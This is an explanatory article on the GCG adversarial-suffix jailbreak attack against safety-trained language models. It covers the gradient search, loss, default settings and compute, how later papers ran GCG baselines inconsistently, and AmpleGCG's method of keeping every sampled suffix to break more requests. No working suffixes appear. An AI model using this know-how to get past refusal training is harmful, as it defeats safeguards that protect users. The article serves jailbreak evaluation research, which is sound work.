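# The GCG attack at its original settings as a baseline in jailbreak research

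## The GCG attack, its original settings and its first results

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is an algorithm that attacks safety-trained language models by searching for a suffix, a short string of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), that makes the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) introduced GCG, along with a set of test requests and results on several models. Many papers proposing new attacks have since compared them with GCG, often by running GCG once per request at the 2023 paper's settings. The measured gap between the two attacks depends on the new attack, but also on how much better GCG would have done with more time, more attempts or other settings.

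### Safety training, jailbreaks and white-box access

To build a chat model, a developer trains a language model on a very large amount of internet text, some of it objectionable, and then trains it further to refuse harmful requests. In the most common method, annotators state which responses they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and reinforcement learning shifts the chat model towards responses with a high predicted score. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) observe that this training works in the average case but does not yet withstand deliberate attacks. They define a jailbreak as a text input designed to bypass safety training and elicit harmful behavior. People wrote most early jailbreaks by hand, using elaborate scenarios, and attempts to automate the process had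 little success before GCG.

GCG needs white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can compute the probability of any response and its gradients. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues point out in *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) that this limits the use of such attacks on closed systems, whose owners do not release the weights. However, the finished suffix is ordinary text, so an attacker can try it on a different model, which is called transfer. Zou and colleagues reported transfer to several commercial chatbots and noticed that suffixes from shorter runs sometimes transferred better.

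A chat program wraps the user's message in a larger prompt, which includes the developer's system prompt and markers that show who is speaking. In GCG, the attacker changes only the suffix and leaves the request and the rest of the prompt as they are.

### The target response and the loss

GCG scores each candidate suffix by how probable it makes an opening phrase that agrees to help and repeats the request. Zou and colleagues expected that a model whose response begins this way would probably go on to give the rest of the answer. They chose not to target a particular harmful answer because many others would serve the attacker equally well, and some may be more probable. An answer to one request is also useless as a target for another. They chose not to target only a first word such as "Sure" because a suffix could produce that word by changing the subject to something harmless.

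The loss is the negative log-probability of that opening. Write $x_{1:n}$ for the tokens of the prompt, suffix included, and $x^\star_{n+1:n+H}$ for the $H$ tokens of the target response. Then

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(x^\star_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^\star_{n+1:n+i-1}).$$

The loss is about 4.6 for a target with a probability of 1%, about 0.7 for a probability of 50%, and zero for a probability of 100%. GCG searches for the suffix with the lowest loss.

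The loss is a proxy for the attacker's goal, but a model may open with an agreement and then decline. One of the judges that Boreiko and colleagues describe, a language model that labels responses safe or unsafe, is explicitly told to label such a response safe. A suffix can therefore fail despite a low loss or succeed with a middling one.

### One step of the search

There are far too many possible suffixes to try them all. Ehghaghi and colleagues estimate that vocabularies run from about 30,000 to 150,000 tokens, so even changing just one token of a 20-token suffix gives at least 600,000 options. GCG uses the gradient to choose which of these to test.

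1. The program represents each suffix token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a one in the token's own place and zeros elsewhere. It treats the entries as continuous quantities and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to them. This gives, for each position and each token in the vocabulary, a linear estimate of how the loss would change if that token stood there.
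2. At each position it shortlists the $k$ tokens with the most negative gradient, which are the ones that promise the largest fall in the loss.
3. It makes $B$ candidate suffixes. Each is a copy of the current suffix with one change: a random position receives a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. It runs the model on every candidate and computes the exact loss.
5. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the current suffix, and the next step starts from there.

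Exact evaluation matters because the linear estimate is poor. The gradient describes only small movements around the current token, and replacing a whole token is a large jump. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026), which replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one that takes less compute, explains that the gradient is used only to build the candidate set, from which a candidate is chosen by its true loss.

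Two details of the procedure matter for later comparisons. GCG draws its candidates at random, so two runs on the same request can end with different suffixes. The published algorithm also compares the candidates only with each other, so the best candidate replaces the current suffix even when its loss is higher. The loss can therefore rise from one step to the next, and the algorithm returns the last suffix, which may not be the best one it found. For their transfer experiments, Zou and colleagues used the suffix with the lowest loss instead.

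Most of this comes from *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), which used a similar gradient-based search to find prompts that would show what a language model had learned about facts or about the sentiment of a sentence. AutoPrompt picks one position in advance, shortlists $k$ tokens for it, evaluates them and keeps the best, whereas GCG spreads its candidates over all positions. Zou and colleagues call the change "seemingly minor" and report that it had a large effect at the same batch size. This is probably because the most useful swap at a given step may be anywhere in the suffix, and AutoPrompt can find it only if it has picked that position.

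### The default settings and what they cost

The 2023 paper used 500 steps, a suffix of 20 tokens, a batch size $B$ of 512 and a top-$k$ of 256. The shortlists hold 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps, and each step tests about a tenth of that number. Later papers adopted these values directly. Boreiko and colleagues, for example, list 512 candidates, 500 steps and 20 tokens as the original settings, and add a rule that stops the run once the loss falls to 0.05.

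A full run evaluates 500 × 512 = 256,000 candidates and computes 500 gradients. To compare this with attacks that work differently, researchers convert it to floating-point operations (FLOPs), which do not depend on the hardware or the efficiency of the code. The usual conversion comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A forward pass takes about $2N$ FLOPs per token, where $N$ is the number of parameters, and the backward pass that yields the gradient takes about $4N$. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) uses the same figures to estimate the compute required for GCG attacks.

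A candidate evaluation is one forward pass. A gradient computation is a forward and a backward pass, so $6N$ per token. For $T$ steps on a prompt of $L$ tokens the cost is

$$C \approx NL\,(2TB + 6T).$$

With the default settings the bracket comes to 515,000. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured an average of 80 to 120 tokens for request and suffix together, so 100 is a fair assumption for $L$. For a model with 7 billion parameters this gives

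$$C \approx 7\times10^{9} \times 100 \times 515{,}000 \approx 3.6\times10^{17}\ \text{FLOPs}.$$

The figure is 2.9 × 10¹⁷ at 80 tokens and 4.3 × 10¹⁷ at 120 tokens. A long system prompt would raise it in proportion. The figure excludes generating and judging responses, which Ehghaghi and colleagues count separately.

Testing candidates uses almost all of the compute. The gradients account for 3,000 of the 515,000 units, about 0.6%. Doubling the number of steps or the batch size therefore roughly doubles the compute, as does a restart, which is a fresh run from another seed or starting suffix. An attack that tests fewer candidates per step can run many more steps with the same compute, so step counts alone are not a fair basis for comparing attacks.

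The default budget is also small. Training takes about $6N$ FLOPs per token, so one default run uses as much compute as training the same model on 8.6 million tokens. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* reports attack compute as a share of pretraining compute. For a model trained on 300 billion tokens, like the Pythia models in that study, a default run's share is about one part in 35,000. Five hundred steps was a convenient length for an experiment, but the algorithm has no natural stopping point there.

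### The first results

Zou and colleagues built a benchmark called AdvBench. It has 500 harmful strings, which the attack must make the model output word for word, and 500 harmful requests, for which any real attempt to comply counts as a success. They attacked two open chat models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Besides AutoPrompt, they ran PEZ and GBDA, which optimize mostly over continuous values and convert the result into tokens.

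The experiments used two designs. In the individual design, the experimenters ran a separate search for each of the first 100 strings and each of the first 100 requests. In the universal design, they optimized one suffix for 25 requests together, then tested it on those 25 and on 100 others not used in the search. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Method | Individual, exact strings | Individual, requests | Universal, 25 training requests | Universal, 100 held-out requests |
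|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| | PEZ | 0 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| | AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| | GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GBDA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | PEZ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| | GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

The two best methods, GCG and AutoPrompt, both succeed on nearly all requests on Vicuna, so those results barely distinguish them. Results on Llama-2 are more informative because it is harder to attack. GCG leads AutoPrompt there by 11 points in the individual design and by about 50 in the universal design. The 11-point lead is not very secure, because the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, given 100 requests per method and treating the two sets of outcomes as independent. The exact strings are a clearer test of the search itself, because scoring them requires no judgment, and GCG is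 far ahead on them on both models.

For requests, the paper counts an attack as successful if the model makes a reasonable attempt at the task, with human judgment where needed. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) says that it follows Zou and colleagues in recording success, and describes a mechanical rule: the attack has worked if the response contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. This rule counts a nonsensical reply as a success, and a compliant reply as a failure if it contains the word "illegal", which is on the list. To interpret a GCG success rate, readers therefore need to know which rule was used.

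### Why 56% and 88% are different measurements

GCG's scores of 56% and 88% are easy to confuse because both are for the same Llama-2 model on the same benchmark, and they appear in the same table. The overview of results in the 2023 paper gives the 88% figure.

Zou and colleagues ran GCG separately on 100 requests, and 56% of those runs ended with a suffix that worked on its own request. The two universal figures, 88% and 84%, both come from a single suffix produced by one search. That suffix worked on 22 of the 25 requests that had guided the search and on 84 of 100 held-out requests. Another seed might have produced a much better or worse suffix, and the table gives no spread for the universal figures. This risk does not apply to the individual figure, which comes from 100 separate searches.

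The searches also differ. The universal version adds up gradients and losses over several requests. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones, which Zou and colleagues found better than optimizing for all 25 at once. Over 500 steps, it can evaluate a candidate on a request up to 25 × 256,000 = 6.4 million times, compared with 256,000 for each individual run. The universal suffix therefore took more computation than any individual suffix, but less than the 100 individual runs combined, which used 25.6 million evaluations.

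On Llama-2, a suffix optimized on other requests succeeded 84% of the time, while suffixes optimized for each request succeeded only 56% of the time, although one would expect the tailored suffixes to do better. The two groups of 100 requests need not be the same, but they come from one benchmark, and a 28-point gap is too large to be due to the choice of requests. Working suffixes of 20 tokens must therefore exist for most requests of this kind, and many of the 44 individual failures were failures to find one in a single run of 500 steps. For this reason, the individual score of default GCG should not be treated as a measure of the method's strength. A new method should be compared with the individual score if it optimizes a suffix for each request, and with the universal score on held-out requests if it uses a single suffix for all of them. Comparing a new method's universal result with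 GCG's 56% would overstate its relative performance by about 30 points.

### How the 2023 paper treated its own baselines

When Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in 2023, they compared it with older methods, giving every method a 20-token suffix and 500 steps. For PEZ and GBDA, they optimized 16 sequences in parallel from random starting points and kept the best one. They ran GCG from a single starting point. Later papers that run GCG once as a baseline therefore give it fewer starting points than Zou and colleagues gave PEZ and GBDA.

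If each step of PEZ or GBDA takes a forward and a backward pass per sequence, then running 16 sequences for 500 steps takes 48,000 units of $NL$ in computation. GCG used 515,000, nearly eleven times as much as either method, even though PEZ and GBDA each had sixteen starts.

AutoPrompt used the same configuration as GCG, including the batch size and top-$k$. This matches the two methods on compute and isolates their one difference, the choice of position, but it does not show AutoPrompt at its best. Shin and colleagues had chosen AutoPrompt's settings by grid search, trying several shortlist sizes and prompt lengths for sentiment analysis, which took two days on eight GPUs. They also returned the best prompt from the whole run, as judged on separate data. A shared configuration can also unintentionally disadvantage one method. With a single position and a shortlist of 256 tokens, AutoPrompt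 has at most 256 different candidates, so at least half the evaluations in a batch of 512 are repeats, while GCG has 5,120 swaps to draw from.

A later experiment suggests that the ranking did not depend on these choices. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents devise new attack algorithms, reran the older methods with the same number of FLOPs for each. Each method had to make five models output sequences of ten random tokens, a task that needs no judge. Averaged over the models, GCG reached a loss of 4.43, AutoPrompt 9.24, GBDA 11.01 and PEZ 11.21. As in the 2023 paper, GCG came first and AutoPrompt second, so GCG kept its lead over its predecessors when computation was equal, at least on this task and without tuning for any of the four.

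Zou and colleagues thought GCG could probably be improved further, for example by borrowing from ARCA, a related method that averages gradients over several possible swaps before making a shortlist. They kept to the basic version "for simplicity", and that version, with its default settings, became a standard of comparison.

A baseline is meant to show what a new idea adds, so the old method and the new one should differ in as little else as possible. An untuned baseline breaks this condition when researchers have adjusted the new attack's settings on the test models, let it run longer or given it several starts. Suppose a new attack scores 90% where default GCG scores 56%, and GCG would have reached 75% with the same amount of tuning and computation. The reported margin is 34 points, of which 15 come from the idea and 19 from the unequal effort. A reader who sees only the first two scores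 cannot separate these parts. *Claudini* warns that comparisons with untuned defaults risk overstating a contribution's novelty, and asks researchers either to tune the older attacks with the same methods or to apply the same tuning to their own.

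## How later papers ran GCG and what scores they reported

Researchers who compare a new attack with GCG can run the algorithm at its 2023 settings, run a version that needs less compute, copy a GCG score from a benchmark, or reuse suffixes that someone else has already found. Recent papers use all four methods, and their GCG scores for the same model can differ by tens of percentage points.

GCG's long running time is one reason for the variety. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG took 16.1 hours to attack Llama-3-8B on 100 requests, or about ten minutes per request, even with shortened runs. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) reports using the equivalent of about 64 hours on an A100 GPU in total to run GCG on 100 requests for each of three models. At that rate, running this one baseline on 300 requests for each of twelve models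 would take about a month on one GPU.

### The 2023 settings copied whole

Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, study merged models, which combine the weights of several fine-tuned copies of one base model. They run GCG at its original 2023 settings, with a 20-token suffix, 500 steps, a top-k of 256 and a batch size of 512. They use the same four values for two newer attacks, TUJA and Guiding-GCG, and mention no restarts for any of the three attacks.

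Using the same settings is a reasonable way to compare these three attacks, since each tests the same number of candidates. Guiding-GCG beats GCG on all six model families, by between 5 and 21 points. TUJA's lead ranges from almost nothing to 25 points. These are transfer scores, because the suffixes were optimized on the base model and tested on merged models, so they are weak evidence of how often GCG breaks the model it was optimized on. They also don't show whether either successor would do better with a different batch size or top-k.

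The match does not extend to BAJ, the paper's new attack. On the Llama-2-7B family, BAJ succeeds 65.8% of the time and GCG 20.7%. BAJ uses an evolutionary search that starts from a population of suffixes, while GCG works on a single suffix. BAJ also optimizes its suffixes on merged models similar to the targets, whereas in the main comparison the older attacks use only the base model. Zhe and colleagues acknowledge the second difference and report a separate comparison in which the older attacks also use merged models. The 45-point margin in the main results combines the effects of the search, the starting points and the choice of model to optimize on.

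GCG-Ensemble, a variant of GCG in the same table, shows how much that last choice can matter. It optimizes its suffixes on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B together and scores 43.6% on the Llama-2-7B family, closing about half the gap between GCG and BAJ. On the Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B families, whose base models were not used in its search, it scores 0.4% and 1.2%, far below ordinary GCG. All these runs use the same 2023 method, so a reader needs to know which models the search used as well as its four numerical settings.

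### Scores taken from a benchmark

HarmBench (2024) is a benchmark that supplies harmful requests, implementations of many attacks and a language model that judges the responses. It also publishes results from its own runs, which other researchers can reuse. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on 13 models with 159 HarmBench requests. It took the GCG results for Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-13B, Qwen-7B and R2D2 from HarmBench, and ran GCG on the other nine models.

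Borrowing GCG scores from HarmBench has advantages. HarmBench's developers had no stake in LatentBreak, so they had no reason to make GCG look weak beside it, and Mura and colleagues use the same requests and judge. However, the GCG column in their table combines runs by two groups, so a difference between two models may partly reflect a difference between the runs. For example, the borrowed score for Llama-2-7B is 32.7%, and their own score for Llama-3-8B is 1.9%. Llama-3 is probably the harder target, but these two scores don't reliably measure how much harder.

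Mura and colleagues ran GCG themselves using nanoGCG, a library that implements the attack, with its "default hyperparameters". They list a 20-token suffix, 500 steps and a top-k of 256, but not the batch size, which determines almost all of the compute, or the number of starting points per request. Readers cannot infer either missing value from the word "default", because a library's defaults can change between versions and may differ from the original paper's.

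LatentBreak had some advantages over this GCG baseline. It replaces words in the request and uses the model's internal activations at one layer to guide its choices. Mura and colleagues chose that layer separately for each model, partly by measuring which one gave the highest success rate on 50 requests. LatentBreak also runs for up to 30 rounds and stops as soon as a judge accepts a response, a check that the published GCG algorithm doesn't have.

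Without a defense, GCG still has a higher success rate than LatentBreak on four of the 13 models (Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-13B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B). The paper's main claim concerns a filter that rejects any prompt containing a stretch of text that a language model finds very improbable. GCG's suffixes look like random tokens, and with the filter on, GCG scores zero on every model. More steps or restarts would probably not change this, because nothing in the GCG loss favors natural text. A weak baseline therefore does little harm to the filtered comparison, but it matters much more for unfiltered results such as LatentBreak's 28.3% against GCG's 1.9% on Llama-3-8B.

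### Smaller batches and shorter runs

Other papers run GCG themselves but reduce its settings. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, propose a defense and test it with six attacks, including GCG. They write that they set the number of steps $T$ to 500, the shortlist size $k$ to 256 and "$T$ as 64". The second $T$ must be a misprint for the batch size $B$, which they list as a setting but otherwise give no value.

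A batch size of 64 is an eighth of the original. In the compute units used earlier, a full run takes $500 \times (2 \times 64 + 6) = 67{,}000$ instead of 515,000, or 13% of the default. Each step tests about 1% of the shortlisted swaps instead of 10%. The other settings (500 steps, top-k 256, 20 tokens) match the default, so a reader who saw only those would mistake this for a standard run.

In a paper about defense, the incentive is the opposite, because a weaker GCG makes the protected model look safer. On Llama-2-7B, GCG's success rate falls from 41.0% on the original model to 23.6% after an existing form of adversarial training and 15.6% after the new one. All three models faced the same attack, so the ranking of the two defenses is fair. The 15.6% is a less reliable estimate of how often GCG could break the defended model, since an attacker could make the search eight times as large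 just by returning to the 2023 settings. Fu and Wang report no restarts. They submit each attack prompt to the model five times, but this samples new responses to a finished suffix without rerunning the search.

Xiu and colleagues limit every attack to 300 iterations, 40% fewer than GCG's usual run. They chose this limit because their own attack, DJA, typically succeeds within 30 rounds of ten iterations each, so the budget is nominally equal but fitted to DJA. Under this limit, DJA averaged 98.8% on four models. In a separate evaluation without a limit, DJA succeeded on every request on all 40 models tested, but some requests took much longer than 300 iterations. The longest run on Mistral-7B lasted 316 rounds, or up to 3,160 iterations.

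An iteration also involves different work in the two attacks. By default, DJA adjusts continuous values and converts them to tokens, while GCG evaluates a whole batch of candidate suffixes at every step. DJA also samples 30 to 100 responses per round and has a scorer rate them. On Llama-3-8B, GCG ran for 16.1 hours and DJA for 3.7. Measured by running time, the limit therefore did not give DJA more compute, although it did stop GCG well short of its own default.

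The scoring may matter more than the limit. Xiu and colleagues count a response from any of the attacks as a success if its weighted score for harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and absence of refusal reaches 0.6. Only DJA uses a similar score, based on the same five qualities, to choose its optimization target. GCG optimizes only for an agreeable opening, so its responses are more likely to fail on usefulness or coherence.

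GCG's scores in this comparison are 42% on Llama-3-8B, 27% on Vicuna-7B, 19% on Qwen2.5-7B and 22% on Mistral-7B. The paper reports an average of 25.5%, but these four scores average 27.5%. The error is small compared with DJA's 98.8%.

The option that takes the least compute is to skip the search and reuse published suffixes on a new model. This measures transfer, even if the results are reported as GCG. In one such evaluation, the success rate on Vicuna-13B was only about 3%. When a reader asked why it was so far below the rates in the 2023 paper, the researchers realized that they had used suffixes optimized for other models and requests. They then added results for GCG optimized on each request, which were similar to those of other effective attacks.

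### Published scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat

Llama-2-7B-Chat is a good model for comparing GCG scores across papers, because it was one of the two models in the 2023 paper and many others have attacked it since. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis list five published scores for GCG on this model and AdvBench:

- 88%, from Zou and colleagues in 2023
- 68%, from Guo and colleagues in the COLD-Attack paper of 2024
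- 43%, from Liu and colleagues in a 2024 paper on an attack called AutoDAN
- 33%, from Zhu and colleagues in a 2024 paper on a different attack, also called AutoDAN
- 23.7%, from Paulus and colleagues in the AdvPrompter paper of 2025

The scores in the list span 64 percentage points, which Dotsinski and Eustratiadis attribute to GCG's "stochastic nature". But they don't give the settings used for each score, and the first entry is the universal score from 2023, for which the corresponding individual score is 56%. A reader who takes the list to be five repetitions of one experiment will overestimate how much GCG's results vary.

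The table lists six of the more fully described scores for GCG, all on Llama-2-7B-Chat, so that readers can see what else changes when the score changes. The last column describes how each paper decided that an attack had worked.

| Score | Source | What was run | Steps and batch size | Requests | Success rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | Zou and colleagues | One universal suffix, on its training requests | 500 and 512 | 25 from AdvBench | Reasonable attempt to comply |
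| 84% | Zou and colleagues | The same suffix, on new requests | 500 and 512 | 100 from AdvBench | Reasonable attempt to comply |
| 56% | Zou and colleagues | One suffix per request | 500 and 512 | 100 from AdvBench | Reasonable attempt to comply |
| 61.0% | Fu and Wang | One suffix per request | 500 and 64 | 50 from HarmBench, 50 from AdvBench | HarmBench judge accepts any of five responses |
| 41.0% | Fu and Wang | The same suffixes | 500 and 64 | The same 100 | HarmBench judge, averaged over five responses |
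| 32.7% | Mura and colleagues | Result copied from HarmBench | Set by HarmBench | 159 from HarmBench | HarmBench judge |

Fu and Wang's two scores come from the same model, suffixes and judge, but differ by 20 points because they count the five responses to each request differently. The lower score is the average success rate, while the higher one counts a request as broken if any of the five responses succeeds. On Gemma-2B, the same change of rule raises GCG's score from 41.8% to 79.0%. A new attack scored on five tries could therefore beat a baseline scored on one by a margin of this size, even if its search were no better.

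The failures were concentrated on particular requests. Five tries broke 61% of requests, but would have broken about $1 - 0.59^5 = 93\%$ if every request had the same 41% chance on each try. The requests that succeeded at least once had an average success rate of about two in three, while the suffix failed all five times on the remaining 39%. Sampling more responses helps when a suffix works only some of the time, but many of the requests that failed every time would probably need a different suffix.

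The gap between the 56% reported in 2023 and HarmBench's 32.7% also comes from differences in measurement. The two studies used different collections of requests, and the 2023 study counted success by human judgment of a reasonable attempt, while HarmBench used a trained classifier. The available scores are not enough to determine how much of the 23-point gap each difference explains. Fu and Wang used an eighth of the batch size and still reported a higher average score than HarmBench. Their 8-point lead is within sampling error, but it suggests that the choice of requests and judge can hide the effect of a large cut in computation.

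System prompts may also cause differences. Mura and colleagues keep each model's default system prompt, which may contain instructions that make refusal more likely. That would make it harder for the suffix to succeed, even though GCG's own settings are unchanged.

Without the universal score of 88%, the four remaining scores in the *Sockpuppetting* list range from 23.7% to 68%, a spread of 44 points. Some papers may have averaged several tries while others accepted any one success. That choice made a 20-point difference on this same model, so it could explain nearly half of the spread, and a different judge or set of requests could explain more. But the list does not show which rule each paper used, so this is only an estimate of what is possible.

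### How much randomness could explain

Whether GCG's random choice of candidates could produce a spread of 44 points depends on how many separate searches stand behind each score.

Suppose a paper runs GCG once on each of $n$ requests, and the run on request $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$. If the runs are independent, the variance of the success rate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{ASR}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i) \le \frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{n},$$

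where $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. Luck on one request tends to cancel out luck on another. With 100 requests, the standard deviation is at most 5 points, and the difference between two papers has a standard deviation of at most about 7. A gap of 44 points is more than six times that. Even if each paper used only 50 requests, the gap would be more than four times the largest possible standard deviation. The right-hand side also covers the luck of drawing one random set of requests rather than another from the same collection.

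If the four scores come from individual attacks, the spread must therefore come mainly from systematic differences, such as in the settings, code, requests or judge, rather than from randomness in the search.

A universal score is much less stable, because a single poor search lowers the result on every request at once. If $q$ is the suffix's success rate on the whole collection of requests, the variance of the measured score is approximately

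$$\operatorname{Var}(q) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{n}.$$

Testing on more requests reduces the second term but not the first, which depends on how much suffixes differ from one another. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports that some GCG suffixes work on many requests that were not used in the search, while others work on far fewer.

A single search for a universal suffix can go very badly, as it did in an experiment by Dotsinski and Eustratiadis. They ran a variant of GCG that lengthens the suffix one token at a time, starting each search from the suffix found at the previous length. On Qwen3-8B, the final suffix worked on only one of 100 new requests. Its loss was unusually high, and they say the optimization probably failed. If a paper had used this run as its only GCG baseline, readers might have concluded that Qwen3-8B resists the attack, when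 another search might have done far better.

Randomness is thus a plausible explanation of low baseline scores for universal attacks and a weak one for individual attacks. If chance were the main cause, researchers could correct for it by repeating the experiment and reporting the spread, but repeating the same setup will only measure the low score more precisely if the cause is a difference in settings or judges.

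### Low GCG scores on newer models

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis raised the question of the spread in reported GCG scores because their GCG baseline was so weak. They ran it on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7B, using the first 100 requests in AdvBench. Without an attack, all three models refused more than 93% of the requests. On Llama-3.1 and Gemma, GCG did about as well as no attack.

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis kept 500 steps and a batch size of 512 but changed several other settings, including the suffix length (10 tokens instead of 20) and the top-k (2,048 instead of 256). This gives 20,480 possible swaps at each step, four times the usual number, but GCG still tests only 512 of them. It draws those 512 at random, so the larger top-k also means that more of them are swaps the gradient ranks poorly. They do not test how much either change weakens the attack.

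They also added two rules for stopping early. One ends the run when the best candidate has not changed for 100 steps, which they acknowledge may slightly lower the success rate. The other ends it when the model would produce the target response by always choosing its most probable next token. The second rule saves compute, but the target is only a proxy for compliance. Gemma in particular often began with something close to the target and then refused. For such a model, the rule can end a search when a lower loss or a different suffix might have produced an answer.

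Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also suggest that newer models have probably been trained against well-known attacks. Fu and Wang's results offer some support because they used the same implementation and judge throughout. In their tests, GCG scored 41.0% on Llama-2-7B and 11.2% on its 8-billion-parameter successor. Mura and colleagues found 1.9% on Llama-3-8B and 13.8% on Gemma-7B, where 8.8% of requests succeeded with no attack. Compared with these scores, the results in *Sockpuppetting* look low but not strange. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis place them at the low end of the published range, but that range is for Llama-2, which they did not attack.

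Other results for recent models are less consistent. The next table compares GCG scores in percent from three papers, each with its own settings and judge.

| Model | Fu and Wang | Mura and colleagues | Xiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (7B, or 13B for Mura) | 84.6 | 89.9 | 27 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 | 79.9 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 | 40.3 | 19 |
| Llama-3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 | 1.9 | 42 |

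The stricter success rule and shorter runs used by Xiu and colleagues could explain their low scores for Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen, but they do not easily explain the score for Llama-3. Both changes should lower the score on every model. Yet Llama-3 is by far the hardest of the four models for GCG in the first two papers, with scores below 12%, and the easiest in the third, at 42%. The papers did not all use the same versions of Llama and Mistral, and each used its own code or a different library, so an implementation detail such as the prompt format may be responsible. The reported settings are not enough to identify the cause.

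A new attack's margin over GCG depends on which reported GCG score is used as the baseline. On Llama-3-8B, an attack with a 60% success rate would lead GCG by 58 points if the baseline were 1.9%, and by 18 points if it were 42%. On Vicuna, the same 60% would beat one reported baseline by 33 points and trail another by 30. The new attack would also have to be tested on the same requests and scored by the same judge as the baseline, so a score copied from another paper is a poor substitute for running GCG under the same conditions.

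*Sockpuppetting* is unusually open about the limits of its GCG baseline. Its attacks insert text at the start of the model's own reply, which requires more control than GCG assumes. Their largest lead over GCG is 82 points on individual requests and 64 points in the universal design. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ask readers to treat these gaps as relative to their own baseline, not to the best that GCG can do. They also decline to interpret gaps of a few points, because they evaluated each suffix only once per request.

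This advice is sound, but a reader who follows it can conclude less than the headline margin suggests. A lead over a weak reproduction of GCG shows only that the new attack beats that reproduction on the requests tested, as scored by the judge used. If the reproduction's success rate is close to the rate with no attack, readers learn little about GCG from the comparison, and the new attack's own success rate is more useful.

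## AmpleGCG and the successful suffixes that a default run discards

A default GCG run samples roughly 256,000 candidates, but the published algorithm returns only the suffix from the last step. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) describes the default rule as picking the suffix with the lowest loss in the whole run, and uses that rule for its baseline. Neither rule checks whether the model complies, so a run can sample a suffix that works and return another that fails.

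### How a suffix with a low loss can fail

A model can write the whole target response and still not help. *Don't Say No* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows one response that introduces the requested material, then apologizes and declines, and another that repeats the target response over and over without answering.

A model can also refuse from the first word despite a low loss. GCG computes the probability of each target token as if the model had already written the tokens before it. After an opening such as "Sure, here is", the rest of the target mostly repeats the request and is easy to predict, so nearly all of the remaining loss can come from the first token. Liao and Sun found this pattern in low-loss suffixes that had failed on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first target token ranked much lower in the model's predictions than the later ones, which were at or near the top.

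GCG might compare two suffixes, A and B, for a target response of 20 tokens. With A, the first token has a probability of 5% and each of the others 99%, so the loss is $3.00 + 0.19 = 3.19$. With B, the first token has a probability of 60% and each of the others 85%, so the loss is $0.51 + 3.09 = 3.60$. GCG selects A because its loss is lower. But a model that always writes its most probable next token will start with the target's first token under B, and probably with a refusal under A. Liao and Sun tried giving the first few tokens more weight in the loss, but this did not remove the problem.

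Zhou and colleagues tested the link between loss and success more directly. During a 500-step run, they sampled 50 suffixes every 25 steps and measured the success rate of each. The most successful suffix did not have the lowest loss, either in the whole run or among the 50 from the last step. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because measured success rates are noisy. The highest of 50 noisy scores will seldom belong to the suffix with the lowest loss, even if loss and success are closely related.

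*Snare* (2026) describes a defense called TrapSuffix, under which GCG's loss keeps falling as the attacker adds steps while the success rate stays at 0%.

### Keeping and trying every suffix

Liao and Sun measured how many working suffixes the default rule discards. They took 30 random requests from AdvBench, ran GCG's search unchanged and saved every candidate it sampled, a step they call overgeneration. They then tried all the saved suffixes on the target model and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. They call GCG with this extra stage "augmented GCG".

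The runs used 256 candidates per step, with 500 steps on Vicuna-7B and 1,000 on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The Llama-2 runs therefore tested as many candidates as a default run, but over twice as many steps. A response generally counted as harmful only if it contained no refusal phrase from a list and the scoring model Beaver-Cost rated it harmful. In the multiple-request setting, Liao and Sun optimized a suffix on 25 other requests and, to save memory, kept only the lowest-loss suffix from each step.

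| Model | Setting | Default ASR (%) | Overgenerate ASR (%) | Successful suffixes per broken request, overgenerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Individual | 20.00 | 76.66 | 12,320.86 |
| | Multiple requests | 23.00 | 83.33 | 129 |
| Vicuna-7B | Individual | 93.33 | 100.00 | 46,204.66 |
| | Multiple requests | 93.33 | 100.00 | 83 |

In the individual setting on Llama-2, the default rule broke 6 of 30 requests. In 17 of the 24 failures, the run had already sampled a suffix that worked, so counting every suffix sampled raises the total to 23. On the other seven requests no candidate worked, so no selection rule could have helped. The sample is small, but Liao and Sun later ran the same procedure on 445 requests and broke Llama-2 on 318 (71%).

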